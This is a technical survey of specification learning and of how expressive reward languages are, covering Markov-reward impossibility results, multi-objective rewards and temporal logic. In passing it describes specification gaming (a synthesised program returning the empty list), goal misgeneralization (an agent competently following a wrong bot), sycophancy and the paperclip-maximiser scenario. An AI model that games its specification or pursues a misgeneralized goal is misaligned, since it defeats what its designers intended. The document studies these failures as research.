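# Specification learning and the expressivity of specification languages

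## What specification learning means and where the idea comes from

Specification learning is a line of research in artificial intelligence that aims to have a machine infer part of its specification from examples, demonstrations or human judgments. A specification states what a system should do by defining which behaviour counts as correct, or as better or worse. People who know what they want often fail to write it down, a difficulty that programmers met long before machine learning and that motivates this research.

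In program synthesis, a person supplies a specification and a computer searches for a program that meets it, but that program may not do what the person wanted. For example, a student who wants a sorting program might require that, for any two positions i and j in the output list A, if i < j then A[i] < A[j]. The search can return a program that always outputs the empty list, which meets the specification because it has no two positions to compare. A program that counts up from 0 until its output is as long as the input also meets it. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the program satisfies the specification literally but misses its purpose. The student's formula is also too strict, since no list with a repeated value can satisfy it. The student can fix both problems by changing A[i] < A[j] to A[i] ≤ A[j] and requiring every value to occur in the output exactly as often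 as in the input.

That repair needs a statement about the input and the output together, and some specification languages have no such statements. A specification language is the set of statements that a specification can use, with rules for what each one means. Suppose a language has only statements about the output. A correct sorting program returns the empty list when its input is empty, so any specification that accepts the correct program must accept the empty list as an output. But then it accepts the empty list for every input, so a program that always returns the empty list passes. If the learner has to express its conclusion in that language, neither better wording nor more examples will help. A language's expressivity is the range of goals that people can state in it, and this limits what a machine can learn in that language.

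Examples are also a specification language, but a weak one. If the student provides ten unsorted lists with their sorted versions, a program that stores those ten pairs meets the specification, whatever it does on other lists.

### The proposal of 2019

The phrase "learning specifications" appears in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a post published on 28 March 2019 by the AI laboratory DeepMind. The post defines a bug as programmers do, as behaviour that is inconsistent with the specification, meaning the system's intended functionality. It later defines a specification mathematically, as a relationship that must hold between a neural network's inputs and outputs. The two definitions give different results in the sorting case, where always returning the empty list is a bug only under the first.

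Most of the post takes the specification as given and discusses how to enforce it. One method searches for the inputs on which a system does worst, and in minutes it found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely. The post also covers training methods that push a network towards meeting a specification, and proofs that it does. Only the last of the four research directions at the end concerns where specifications come from. Kohli and colleagues wrote that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, so more capable agents would have to start from partial human specifications and learn the rest from evaluative feedback, meaning people's judgments of what the system did. The item is two sentences long and names no algorithm or experiment.

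Pushmeet Kohli, who led the team, said more about the underlying problem a few weeks later in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*). Robert Wiblin asked whether anyone would be able to formally verify the safety of machine learning systems. Kohli thought the proofs were hard, but of a kind that researchers had made progress on before. He worried more about how to state what should be proved, because "you can only verify what you can specify."

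His argument moves from less expressive specification languages to more expressive ones, starting with input-output pairs, such as a network's training examples. Checking a network against these examples is easy, since it only requires running each input and comparing the answers. But the examples only partly describe what people want, and a network can match them all by memorising them.

A more general kind of property covers inputs that nobody has listed, such as the requirement that a small change to an image leave its label unchanged. Formally, for an image x and a tolerance ε, every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε at each pixel must get the same label as x. Networks easily violate this property. In the DeepMind post, a classifier that is more than 99% confident that a picture shows a sloth becomes more than 99% confident that it shows a race car after a change of at most 0.0078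 per pixel. There are too many images x′ to test individually, so a verifier encloses them all in a box and computes, layer by layer, a box that must contain every output the network could produce for them. If every point in the final box gives the right label the highest score, the property holds for every x′. If the box is too loose, the method may fail to prove a true property, but it will not prove a false one. The property captures very little of what people want from a classifier, since a network that labels every image "sloth" satisfies it fully.

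For the rest, people rely on human concepts. Kohli gave the example of detecting cars. Someone explains that a car has four wheels and can drive itself, the listener calls a child's four-wheeled scooter a car, and the first person adds that a car is bigger and that people can sit inside it. This works between two people because they already share most of the concepts involved, and Kohli asked whether a machine shares them too. This issue is called grounding, the link between a word or symbol in a specification and the things in the world it should refer to. Kohli accepted Wiblin's suggestion to test grounding by changing the situation and seeing whether the machine still applies the concept correctly. Proving it is harder, because a verifier can compare a network with an equation, but there is no equation for a concept like "cat".

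Kohli added that the problem grows with the scope of the system. A narrow system can use a narrow specification language, but a system that could in principle take on any problem would need a language in which people could state any task. He did not claim to know what that language would be. Formal guarantees still depend on the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier's certificate covers only what the description of acceptable effects contains, however good the verifier is.

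### How new is the problem?

Kohli regarded all this as continuous with software engineering, where decades of work on testing and verification have made crashes much rarer. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the interview for a newsletter in 2019, liked the analogy but doubted that it applied to advanced AI. Mistakes in traffic light software can be extremely harmful, he wrote, but engineers can presumably specify the safety constraints formally. Mistakes in advanced AI systems can be just as harmful, and nobody can write the formal specification. Shah granted that Kohli had identified specification learning as a key area of research, but still thought the missing specification made the problem different in kind from earlier ones. He expected Kohli to disagree and was not sure why.

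Shah's contrast probably overstates how well ordinary software is specified. In *Specification Engineering*, their report on a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, Chechik, Kang and colleagues concede that little is understood about what makes a specification correct or how to check that it reflects what a user wants. The participants disagreed about what a specification is. Some meant a document that describes expected behaviour, while others included almost any software artefact, even code. AI systems do not always lack a specification, either. In a talk at the seminar, Ekaterina Komendantskaya pointed out that a neural network that brakes a car comes with no specification, but engineers often know the critical distance to an obstacle and can write that down and verify it. This partly answers Shah, but a rule about distance to obstacles works only if the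 car recognises obstacles, and nobody has a formal definition of those. Shah still seems to be right about tasks that depend on human concepts.

A reader later asked Shah where in the interview Kohli had discussed specification learning. Shah quoted the passage about verifying and specifying, but said that on a second reading it was perhaps more accurately about the expressivity of the specification language. The reader also asked whether there was a fuller account of learning specifications from evaluative feedback, and Shah didn't know of one.

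The programme has mostly gone ahead under other names. Software engineers use the term specification mining for inferring rules from records of a program's behaviour. One of the Dagstuhl talks applied this to smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that usually come without a specification. Another talk, by Daniel Neider, covered temporal logic sketching, which is closer to the "partial human specifications" of 2019. An engineer writes a formula about how a system should behave over time, leaves blank the parts that are hard to formalise, and supplies examples of desired and undesired behaviour. An algorithm then fills the blanks so that the formula agrees with the examples. The "evaluative feedback" half of the proposal roughly matches how developers train a reward model on human comparisons. The name itself came back in 2026, as "spec learning", for work on inferring written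 principles from preference judgments.

The underlying problem remains on the research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists specification and validation ("defining the system's purpose") under a separate heading from verification. That heading includes methods to prevent and measure sycophancy, the tendency of a model to affirm users' harmful beliefs.

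### Three gaps

Specification learning tries to close the gap between what people want and what they write. This is one of three separate gaps between what people want and what a system does, so a better specification fixes only some failures.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that nobody will close that gap completely. Drawing on earlier research into contracts between people, it explains that a foolproof specification of unacceptable behaviour could require spelling out an exponentially large number of cases. The paper concludes that developers will have to accept something weaker than a complete guarantee, as aviation does when it keeps catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. It proposes handling the ambiguity by blocking an agent's action whenever at least one plausible reading of the safety specification makes a violation too probable.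 However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a mismatch between the written goal and the human goal does not by itself show a significant defect, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system. The empty-list loophole does no harm if the search never comes across it, though a strong search is more likely to do so.

Having a machine write the specification does not obviously close the gap either. At Dagstuhl, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed reported preliminary results from a study that gave human participants and AI agents the same task of designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents but lost context and committed to details too early, and he called these documents "specifictions".

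The next gap is between what people write and what the system learns. Three years after the newsletter, Shah returned to this gap in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the outset. It received a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, steering skilfully round obstacles and collecting repeated negative rewards, even though it could observe those rewards. The reward was correct, but "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the bot" had led to the same behaviour throughout training, and the agent's behaviour fitted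 the second.

In another of their examples, changing the training situations fixed the problem. An agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept gathering shields in longer episodes even when the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. Whether the short episodes count as a fault in the specification depends partly on how the term is defined. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "specification" broadly enough to include the training environment and the training algorithm, so by its definition the designers of the 25-step version misspecified the task. If a specification only states what counts as good behaviour, they specified the task correctly and the agent learned something else. This narrower definition is better for comparing languages, since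 changing the language would not have made the episodes longer.

The last gap is between what a system has learned and what it does. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Its skills had failed; it was not pursuing a wrong goal in any useful sense. The 2019 DeepMind post similarly describes agents that matched people on average at navigating 3D mazes but failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. Such breakdowns can look worse on a test than goal misgeneralization but do less damage, because a stuck agent scores about zero, while an agent that competently follows the wrong bot loses many points.

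In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team had drawn a related distinction between the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they implement) and the revealed specification (the one that best describes what the system does). The difference between the ideal and design specifications is the gap between what designers want and what they write. The difference between the design and revealed specifications combines the other two gaps. Combining them makes sense for an observer who sees only behaviour, but it doesn't show whether more varied training or more reliable skills would help.

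In specification learning, a machine infers a specification from examples or verdicts that people supply, which adds another learner to the process. The inferred specification can fit every example and still be wrong elsewhere, just as "follow the bot" fitted all of the training. A mismatch can therefore arise twice, first between what people meant and what the machine infers, and again between the inferred specification and what a system learns by training on it.

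### Policies, orderings and expressivity

Comparing specification languages requires exact definitions. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) provide these for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. They first define an environment, separately from the agent's goal, as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, and the probabilities of starting in each state.

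Suppose a robot can be in two places, a dock and a kitchen, and starts at the dock. It has two actions, staying put and switching places, and both always work. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. If the policy always picks the same action in a given state, the robot either goes to the kitchen and stays there, moves back and forth forever, or never leaves the dock. Each of these produces one trajectory, an infinite sequence of states and actions such as dock, switch, kitchen, stay, kitchen, stay, and so on.

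Now add a goal in the most common language, the Markov reward. This is a number R(s, a, s′) for each step, which depends only on the state s before the step, the action a and the state s′ after it. The discounted return of a trajectory adds these numbers up and gives later ones less weight:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. When chance is involved, the value of a policy is the average return over the trajectories it can produce. If γ = 0.9 and the robot earns 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen and 0 otherwise, going to the kitchen and staying there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Shuttling earns 1 on every other step, for a discounted total of about 5.26. Never leaving the dock earns 0.

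A goal in this sense is a policy ordering, a ranking of every policy against every other, with ties allowed. Subramani and colleagues compare languages by the orderings they can express because training often stops short of the best policy, and the agent then needs the right signal about the other policies. Suppose someone changes the robot's reward so that each trip from the kitchen back to the dock carries a penalty of 2. Going to the kitchen and staying there is still best, at 10, but shuttling now comes to about −4.2, which is worse than never leaving the dock. The two rewards have the same best policy, but a robot that has not found it yet would learn quite different things from them.

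One specification language is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can express every policy ordering that the other can, so a single environment is enough to refute the claim. Consider a language whose statements pass or fail a whole trajectory, such as "the robot is in the kitchen at some point", and which ranks policies by their probability of passing. Each of the robot's three behaviours produces exactly one trajectory, so each passes with probability 0 or 1, and the language cannot give them three different ranks. It therefore cannot express the first reward's ordering of 10 above 5.26 above 0, and is not at least as expressive as Markov rewards. This does not show that Markov rewards can express everything the pass-or-fail language can, since two languages may each express orderings that the other cannot.

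The choice of a specification language depends on tractability as well as expressivity. A language is tractable if a system can find good behaviour for a goal stated in it with feasible data and computation. A language in which people could write down any ordering would be the most expressive, but it may allow a goal that no known method can train an agent to pursue. Learning sets a further limit, because the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. Someone who watches the robot drive to the kitchen and stay there cannot tell whether its goal is to be in the kitchen as much as possible or merely to get there once. A learner whose language can express only one of those goals will settle on it without detecting the ambiguity.

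So three questions apply to any specification language: what people can say in it, whether a machine can learn statements in it from people, and whether a system can optimise for those statements or a verifier can check them. The Markov reward is the natural starting point, since most of reinforcement learning uses it and, according to an old conjecture called the reward hypothesis, it is enough for any goal.

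## What a reward given step by step can and cannot say

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis. He proposed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected value of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". This signal is the reward, a single number. Sutton did not specify in this statement what counts as a goal or what the number may depend on. In practice, researchers nearly always let it depend only on the latest step, which makes it a Markov reward.

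They have a computational reason for this. With a Markov reward, what an agent can still earn from a state does not depend on how it got there, so each state needs only one value:

V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of the average of R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)

Dynamic programming methods solve this equation, and most of reinforcement learning builds on them. For the robot that earns 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen, V(kitchen) = 1 + 0.9 × V(kitchen), which gives 10 without having to add up infinitely many rewards. If the reward could depend on everything the robot had done, each possible history might need its own value, and with two actions there are over a million histories after 20 steps.

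*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives this explosion as one reason for studying Markov rewards. Another is that economists, biologists and psychologists also tend to treat reward as the immediate worth of a situation, such as the cost of buying a solar panel.

### What counts as a task

Abel and colleagues imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Whether any Markov reward conveys Alice's task depends on what a task is. If it is only a single best policy, a Markov reward can convey it almost trivially, since Alice can give Bob a reward of 1 whenever he does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. But naming the best policy doesn't rank the others, as the kitchen robot's two rewards showed.

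Abel and colleagues therefore study three richer ways to define a task. Alice may name a set of acceptable policies, each of which must earn more reward than every policy outside the set. A strict version also requires the acceptable policies to earn exactly the same reward, while a loose version lets them differ. She may instead rank policies, leaving out any she has no view about. Or she may rank trajectories of a fixed length, for a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. All the policies are deterministic, meaning that they never choose at random.

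Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three readings, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

### Keeping to the same side

Suppose a cleaning robot starts in corridor 1 or corridor 2 with equal probability, then alternates between them whatever it does. In each corridor it can keep left (action a) or keep right (action b). The people who walk there don't mind which side it picks but want it to keep to the same side in both. The policy ab keeps left in corridor 1 and right in corridor 2, and the other policies are named the same way. The task is to rank both aa and bb above both ab and ba.

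With γ = 0.9, the discount weights again add up to 10, and on average half of that weight falls on each corridor. The next corridor is always the other one, so the reward comes down to four numbers. The average returns are:

J(aa) = 5 R(1, a) + 5 R(2, a)

J(bb) = 5 R(1, b) + 5 R(2, b)

J(ab) = 5 R(1, a) + 5 R(2, b)

J(ba) = 5 R(1, b) + 5 R(2, a)

The top two lines add up to five times the sum of all four rewards, and so do the bottom two. Therefore:

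J(aa) + J(bb) = J(ab) + J(ba)

If aa and bb both beat ab and ba, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right, so no choice of the four numbers works. For example, if Alice gives a reward of 1 for keeping left in either corridor, aa earns 10, ab and ba earn 5, and bb earns 0. If she also gives a reward of 1 for keeping right, all four earn 10.

Equal visits simplify the sums, but the problem arises without them. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state will improve it. Changing one action in bb gives ab or ba, which the task ranks lower, so bb must be optimal. The same is true of aa. But if both are optimal, then left and right are equally good in each corridor, so ab and ba are optimal too. Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the agent must take a different action in each state, and report that no reward can express it under any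 choice of transitions or discount factor. Their grid version, "always move the same direction", fails for the same reason.

### Finding a reward when there is one

Alice can detect such failures without trial and error by using an algorithm from Abel and colleagues that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A policy's average return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The environment fixes the multipliers and only the rewards are unknown, so requiring one policy to beat another by at least ε gives a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for systems of such inequalities, finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, these rewards are suitable, but in the corridors it is exactly zero, so no suitable reward exists.

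Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them only with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, which is enough by the argument about single changes. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but only 8 are one change away from any given policy. If Alice can use any numbers as rewards, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. If she must choose rewards from a fixed finite list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no fast general method exists.

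Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random tasks to see how often a reward exists. Their standard setting had four states, three actions, random transitions, a discount factor of 0.95 and two acceptable policies. They varied six features one at a time and drew 200 random tasks for each data point. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward. The expressible share fell as the set of acceptable policies grew, and it fell most strikingly as the policies in the set became less alike. The loose version of a task was expressible more often than the strict one. These results show that inexpressible tasks aren't limited to contrived cases. They don't show how often people's actual goals are inexpressible, because people don't draw their goals at random from a list of policies.

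A second experiment used a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. The usual reward there is +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. Under Alice's two acceptable policies, the agent was extremely cautious. Next to the fire, it took the safe action at right angles to the way it needed to go and relied on a slip to make progress. Over 50 repetitions of 250 episodes each, an agent with the algorithm's reward quickly learned an acceptable policy, while an agent with the usual reward ended up with a policy that was slightly off. The experiment checks that the method works, but it isn't evidence that the method saves effort, since Alice had to know the right policies before she could ask for the reward.

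### Adding memory to the state

The corridor robot fails because a Markov reward cannot depend on whether the robot's current action matches its previous one. Alice can fix that by adding the previous action to the state, so that "corridor 2, having just kept left" and "corridor 2, having just kept right" become different states. She then gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot keeps to the same side as in the previous step, and 0 otherwise. The first step gets 0 because there is no earlier action to match. After that, aa and bb get 1 at every step, for a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while ab and ba switch sides every time and get 0.

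The new reward is still Markov because it depends only on the latest state and action. The repair changes only the description of the state. So whether a Markov reward can express a task always depends on how the state is described. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general version of this repair.

Adding memory increases the number of states, though. Counting the two starting states, in which nothing has happened yet, the corridor robot now has six states instead of two, and 64 deterministic policies instead of 4. Remembering more steps multiplies the states again. Reward machines limit this growth by storing only the stage that a task has reached.

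Alice could also remember the robot's previous action herself and reward the robot accordingly, without showing it that action. The four original policies would still earn 9, 9, 0 and 0, so the reward would rank them correctly and express the goal. But the goal would be harder to learn, because keeping left in corridor 2 would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0 for no reason the robot could see, and dynamic programming would no longer be reliable.

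### Five axioms

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. Their answer shows which goals need memory and which can't be expressed as a step-by-step reward even with it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. A history is a finite run of observations and actions, and a lottery gives each history a probability.

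The first four axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness means that for every pair of lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate, since the chocolate is common to both. Continuity means that if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

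Preferences that satisfy all four behave as if each history h had a utility u(h) and the better lottery were the one with the higher average utility. Alice can turn this utility into a step-by-step reward by giving the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the right total, but she may need to remember the entire history to work out each one.

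Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal indifference, to remove that need. Suppose one step t comes before either of two histories, A and B. The axiom requires that adding t in front multiplies the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on t and lies between 0 and 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) stands for the utility of the step t alone, this becomes:

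u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

Bowling and colleagues prove that a discounted sum of Markov rewards can represent preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy all five axioms.

The goal of keeping to the same side violates the fifth axiom. After "corridor 1, left", the history "corridor 2, left" is better than "corridor 2, right", but after "corridor 1, right" it is worse. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a difference but not reverse it, so no utilities assigned to the two histories alone fit both cases. Abel and colleagues give a different kind of counterexample, in which Alice cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that goals are about histories, so two policies that produce the same histories achieve a goal equally well. This seems fair for goals about outcomes, though someone who wants a safe response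 to an emergency that never arises might object.

Another caveat is that the theorem allows a different discount factor for each kind of step, while most of reinforcement learning uses one factor γ for every step. A step that finishes the task can have a factor of 0, so that nothing afterwards counts, while ordinary steps have a factor of 1. With a single fixed factor, Alice would have to record "already finished" in the state. So a goal can satisfy all five axioms and still have no Markov reward with a fixed discount factor. Silviu Pitis had argued in 2019 that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational.

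### Are goals that break the axioms reasonable?

Many ordinary requests, such as asking a robot to keep to one side, depend on what happened earlier. These requests break temporal indifference, but a reward with memory can express them. Memory does not help with a goal that breaks independence or continuity, because even a reward that depends on the entire history still amounts to averaging one number per history.

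Penalising variance breaks independence. Suppose an agent's score is its average return minus three times the variance. It prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. A coin flip between 1 and 0 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of −0.25, so the agent prefers the certain 0. It turns down a free chance of getting 1, which is hard to defend. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar goal and attribute the problem to temporal indifference, which a larger state would overcome. In their example, the agent must remember an earlier random reward to make the right choice. A larger state fixes that, but it doesn't stop the agent from turning down the free chance.

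Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a more sensible form of caution. They compare a guaranteed return of 5 with a gamble that returns 11 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists model this preference by averaging a concave function of the total, such as its square root, which grows more slowly as the total rises. The square root of 5 is about 2.24, while the gamble's average square root is about 1.66. Under this model, the best choice depends on what the agent already has. If it has 100, the gamble is slightly better, with an average square root of about 10.27 against 10.25 for the guaranteed 5.

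Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce this goal. If γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, then the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return from the other, so it cannot be the other's square root. In a particular environment, many of those trajectories are impossible, so a suitable reward may still exist. Without discounting, Alice can also include the running total in the state and reward the increase in its square root at each step. Her goal satisfies independence and violates only temporal indifference.

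Goals with several objectives are harder to repair. Suppose a nursing robot serves two wards. Spending all its time in the first gives the wards benefits of (10, 0), spending it all in the second gives (0, 10), and splitting its time gives (5, 5). A manager who judges a policy by the ward that does worst ranks the split highest. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several objectives, then a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. No weighted sum reproduces the manager's ranking, because all three policies tie under equal weights and one of the single-ward policies ranks highest under unequal weights. Therefore no Markov reward reproduces it either. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all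 its members are.

Judging by the worst-off ward breaks independence, since the two extremes are equally bad and an even mixture of them is better than either. Limits on averages break it too. Bowling and colleagues construct an example, and a van with a fuel limit is another. Suppose the van must deliver as many parcels as it can while using at most 10 litres a day on average. Plan A delivers 20 parcels on 10 litres, plan B delivers 30 on 12, and plan C delivers 10 on 8. On its own, A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. But the preference reverses when a coin flip mixes each plan with C, because B and C average 20 parcels on 10 litres, while A and C average only 15 parcels on 9.

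Whether that is reasonable probably depends on what the average represents. A manager with a hundred vans and a monthly fuel budget can reasonably send half of them on B and half on C. But a single van with a 10-litre tank cannot complete B on the days when it comes up, however little fuel C would have used. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues suggest that the right behaviour after some history should not depend on pasts that did not happen. Averaging over B and C for the single van violates this principle, but the manager's plan does not, because it averages over vans that all exist.

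Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose an agent puts safety first and considers cleaning only when choosing between equally safe policies. It would give up any amount of cleaning for the smallest reduction in risk, and because nearly everything it does changes the risk slightly, it would rarely clean. Few people who say "safety first" want that. If the agent has finitely many policies to choose from, a weighted sum of safety and cleaning produces the same ranking as strict priority, provided the weight on safety is large enough. The weighted sum fails only when policies can randomise, because differences in safety can then be arbitrarily small.

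Completeness may be the least plausible axiom for human values. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable, and being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. They also consider psychological evidence that people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and reply that expressing a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. This defends the theorem, but it doesn't help a machine that has to infer the goal from people's behaviour or judgments. As Skalse and Abate point out, most methods that learn rewards assume a scalar Markov reward from the start, so they fit one even when no such reward can express the person's goal.

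Skalse and Abate's remaining class, which they call modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires only that the agent always has a way back. In any one environment, a Markov reward can express this, for example by penalising every state with no way back. But a fire door may lock behind a robot in one building and not in another, so the penalised states have to change with the building. In a related result from Abel and colleagues, two environments swap the effects of two actions. A reward can express the same task in each environment, but no single reward works in both.

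Subramani and colleagues define expressivity separately for each environment, and by that definition Markov rewards can express modal tasks. Skalse and Abate object that writing out the penalties requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is meant to do without. They seem right about that, but the obstacle is Alice's lack of knowledge, and she can express the goal as a Markov reward once she knows enough about the environment.

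### One number or several?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis. It proposes that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Course slides from McGill University present the paper as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could be a single problem that covers all of AI.

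This claim requires only that there be some reward whose pursuit, in a rich enough world, calls for every ability, not that there be a reward for every goal. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to classify pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Read this way, their hypothesis is not refuted by the corridor robot or any other counterexample above. They also defend the single number as the general case, arguing that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that a solution to the general problem also solves the special ones.

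*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that lists of rewards are the more general case. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but a method for single rewards can't always handle lists. A list also keeps information that a sum discards. An agent that learns separately about cleaning, energy use and safety can adapt almost at once when its owner's priorities change, and it can report which trade-off it made. An agent that has observed only the total lacks the information to do either.

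A list of rewards can express more than a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards characterises it. In the corridors, two rewards are enough, without any memory. Let the first give the robot −1 for keeping left in corridor 1 and −1 for keeping right in corridor 2. Then ab gets −10, aa and bb get −5, and ba gets 0, so requiring at least −5 excludes only ab. A second reward with the penalties reversed excludes only ba. However, the theorem covers only deterministic policies. A robot that picks a side at random at every step also averages −5 on both rewards, so it passes even though it doesn't keep to one side.

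Silver and colleagues are right about risk, but only if the state records the running total. Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology, less convincingly. They note that animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain, and that the value of food rises with hunger, which they take as evidence against a single objective. But hunger is part of an animal's state, and a Markov reward can depend on the state. They also accept that an agent with a scalar reward might develop several internal objectives, much as evolution's single objective of reproduction produced animals with many drives. This concedes much of Silver and colleagues' claim about what could happen. Vamplew and colleagues mainly dispute whether anyone should build AI that way, since they think designing the separate objectives directly is easier and safer.

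Vamplew and colleagues begin their case for safety with the pebble collector, which they find strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent takes over every available resource to make paperclips. They object that Silver and colleagues offer no guidance on which reward would be safe. Separate objectives would make such an agent easier to inspect and correct, but an objective that its designers forgot would be missing whether the objectives were kept separate or summed. Vamplew and colleagues concede that their approach does not guarantee a manageable superhuman AI.

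On expressivity, the two sides differ over when to combine the objectives. Silver and colleagues combine them at every step and then add up the results over time, while Vamplew and colleagues add up each objective over time and then combine the totals. The order makes no difference with fixed weights, but it does with a rule such as "judge by the worst-off ward". A scalar reward can express that rule only if the state includes a running total for each ward. Even then, the score for each run would depend on the ward that did worst in that run. A robot that chose a ward by coin toss and spent the whole run there would therefore score 0, although both wards would do equally well on average.

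## Goals written in temporal logic

Suppose someone wants a robot to reach its charger eventually and never touch water. The rule about water applies to every step the robot takes, so it is a condition on the whole run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such conditions. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking programs, and researchers in reinforcement learning later adopted it because writing rewards by hand is difficult and error-prone.

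### How to read a formula

An LTL formula starts from propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false at each step. Here they are *charger* ("the robot is at the charger") and *water* ("the robot is touching water"). The formula combines them using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and four temporal operators, which concern the current step and the steps after it:

- X a: a is true at the next step.
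- F a: a is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G a: a is true now and at every later step ("always").
- a U b: b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that ("until").

The robot's task is:

F charger ∧ G ¬water

Runs in LTL never end, so a short example has to repeat its last state forever. If the robot goes from the hall to the charger and stays there, both halves of the formula are true, so the formula is true. If it crosses a puddle on the way, it still reaches the charger, but G ¬water is false, so the whole formula is false. A third run shows how this formula differs from a similar one that uses "until":

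| Run | F charger ∧ G ¬water | ¬water U charger |
|---|---|---|
| hall, charger, charger, … | true | true |
| hall, puddle, charger, charger, … | false | false |
| hall, charger, puddle, puddle, … | false | true |

The "until" formula forbids water only before the robot reaches the charger. The English request "reach the charger without touching water" could mean that, or it could mean that the robot must also avoid water afterward.

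### What formulas add to Markov rewards

Formulas can express the order of events. F (pickup ∧ F destination) means that a taxi eventually picks up its passenger and then eventually reaches the destination. Formulas can also express permanence. F G upright means that a pendulum eventually stays upright forever, while G F upright only requires it to be upright infinitely often.

The corridor robot from the previous section had to keep to the same side in both corridors, and no Markov reward could express this requirement without extra memory. If the propositions record which side the robot is on, the formula G left ∨ G right expresses it. The two consistent policies satisfy the formula with probability 1, and the two inconsistent ones satisfy it with probability 0.

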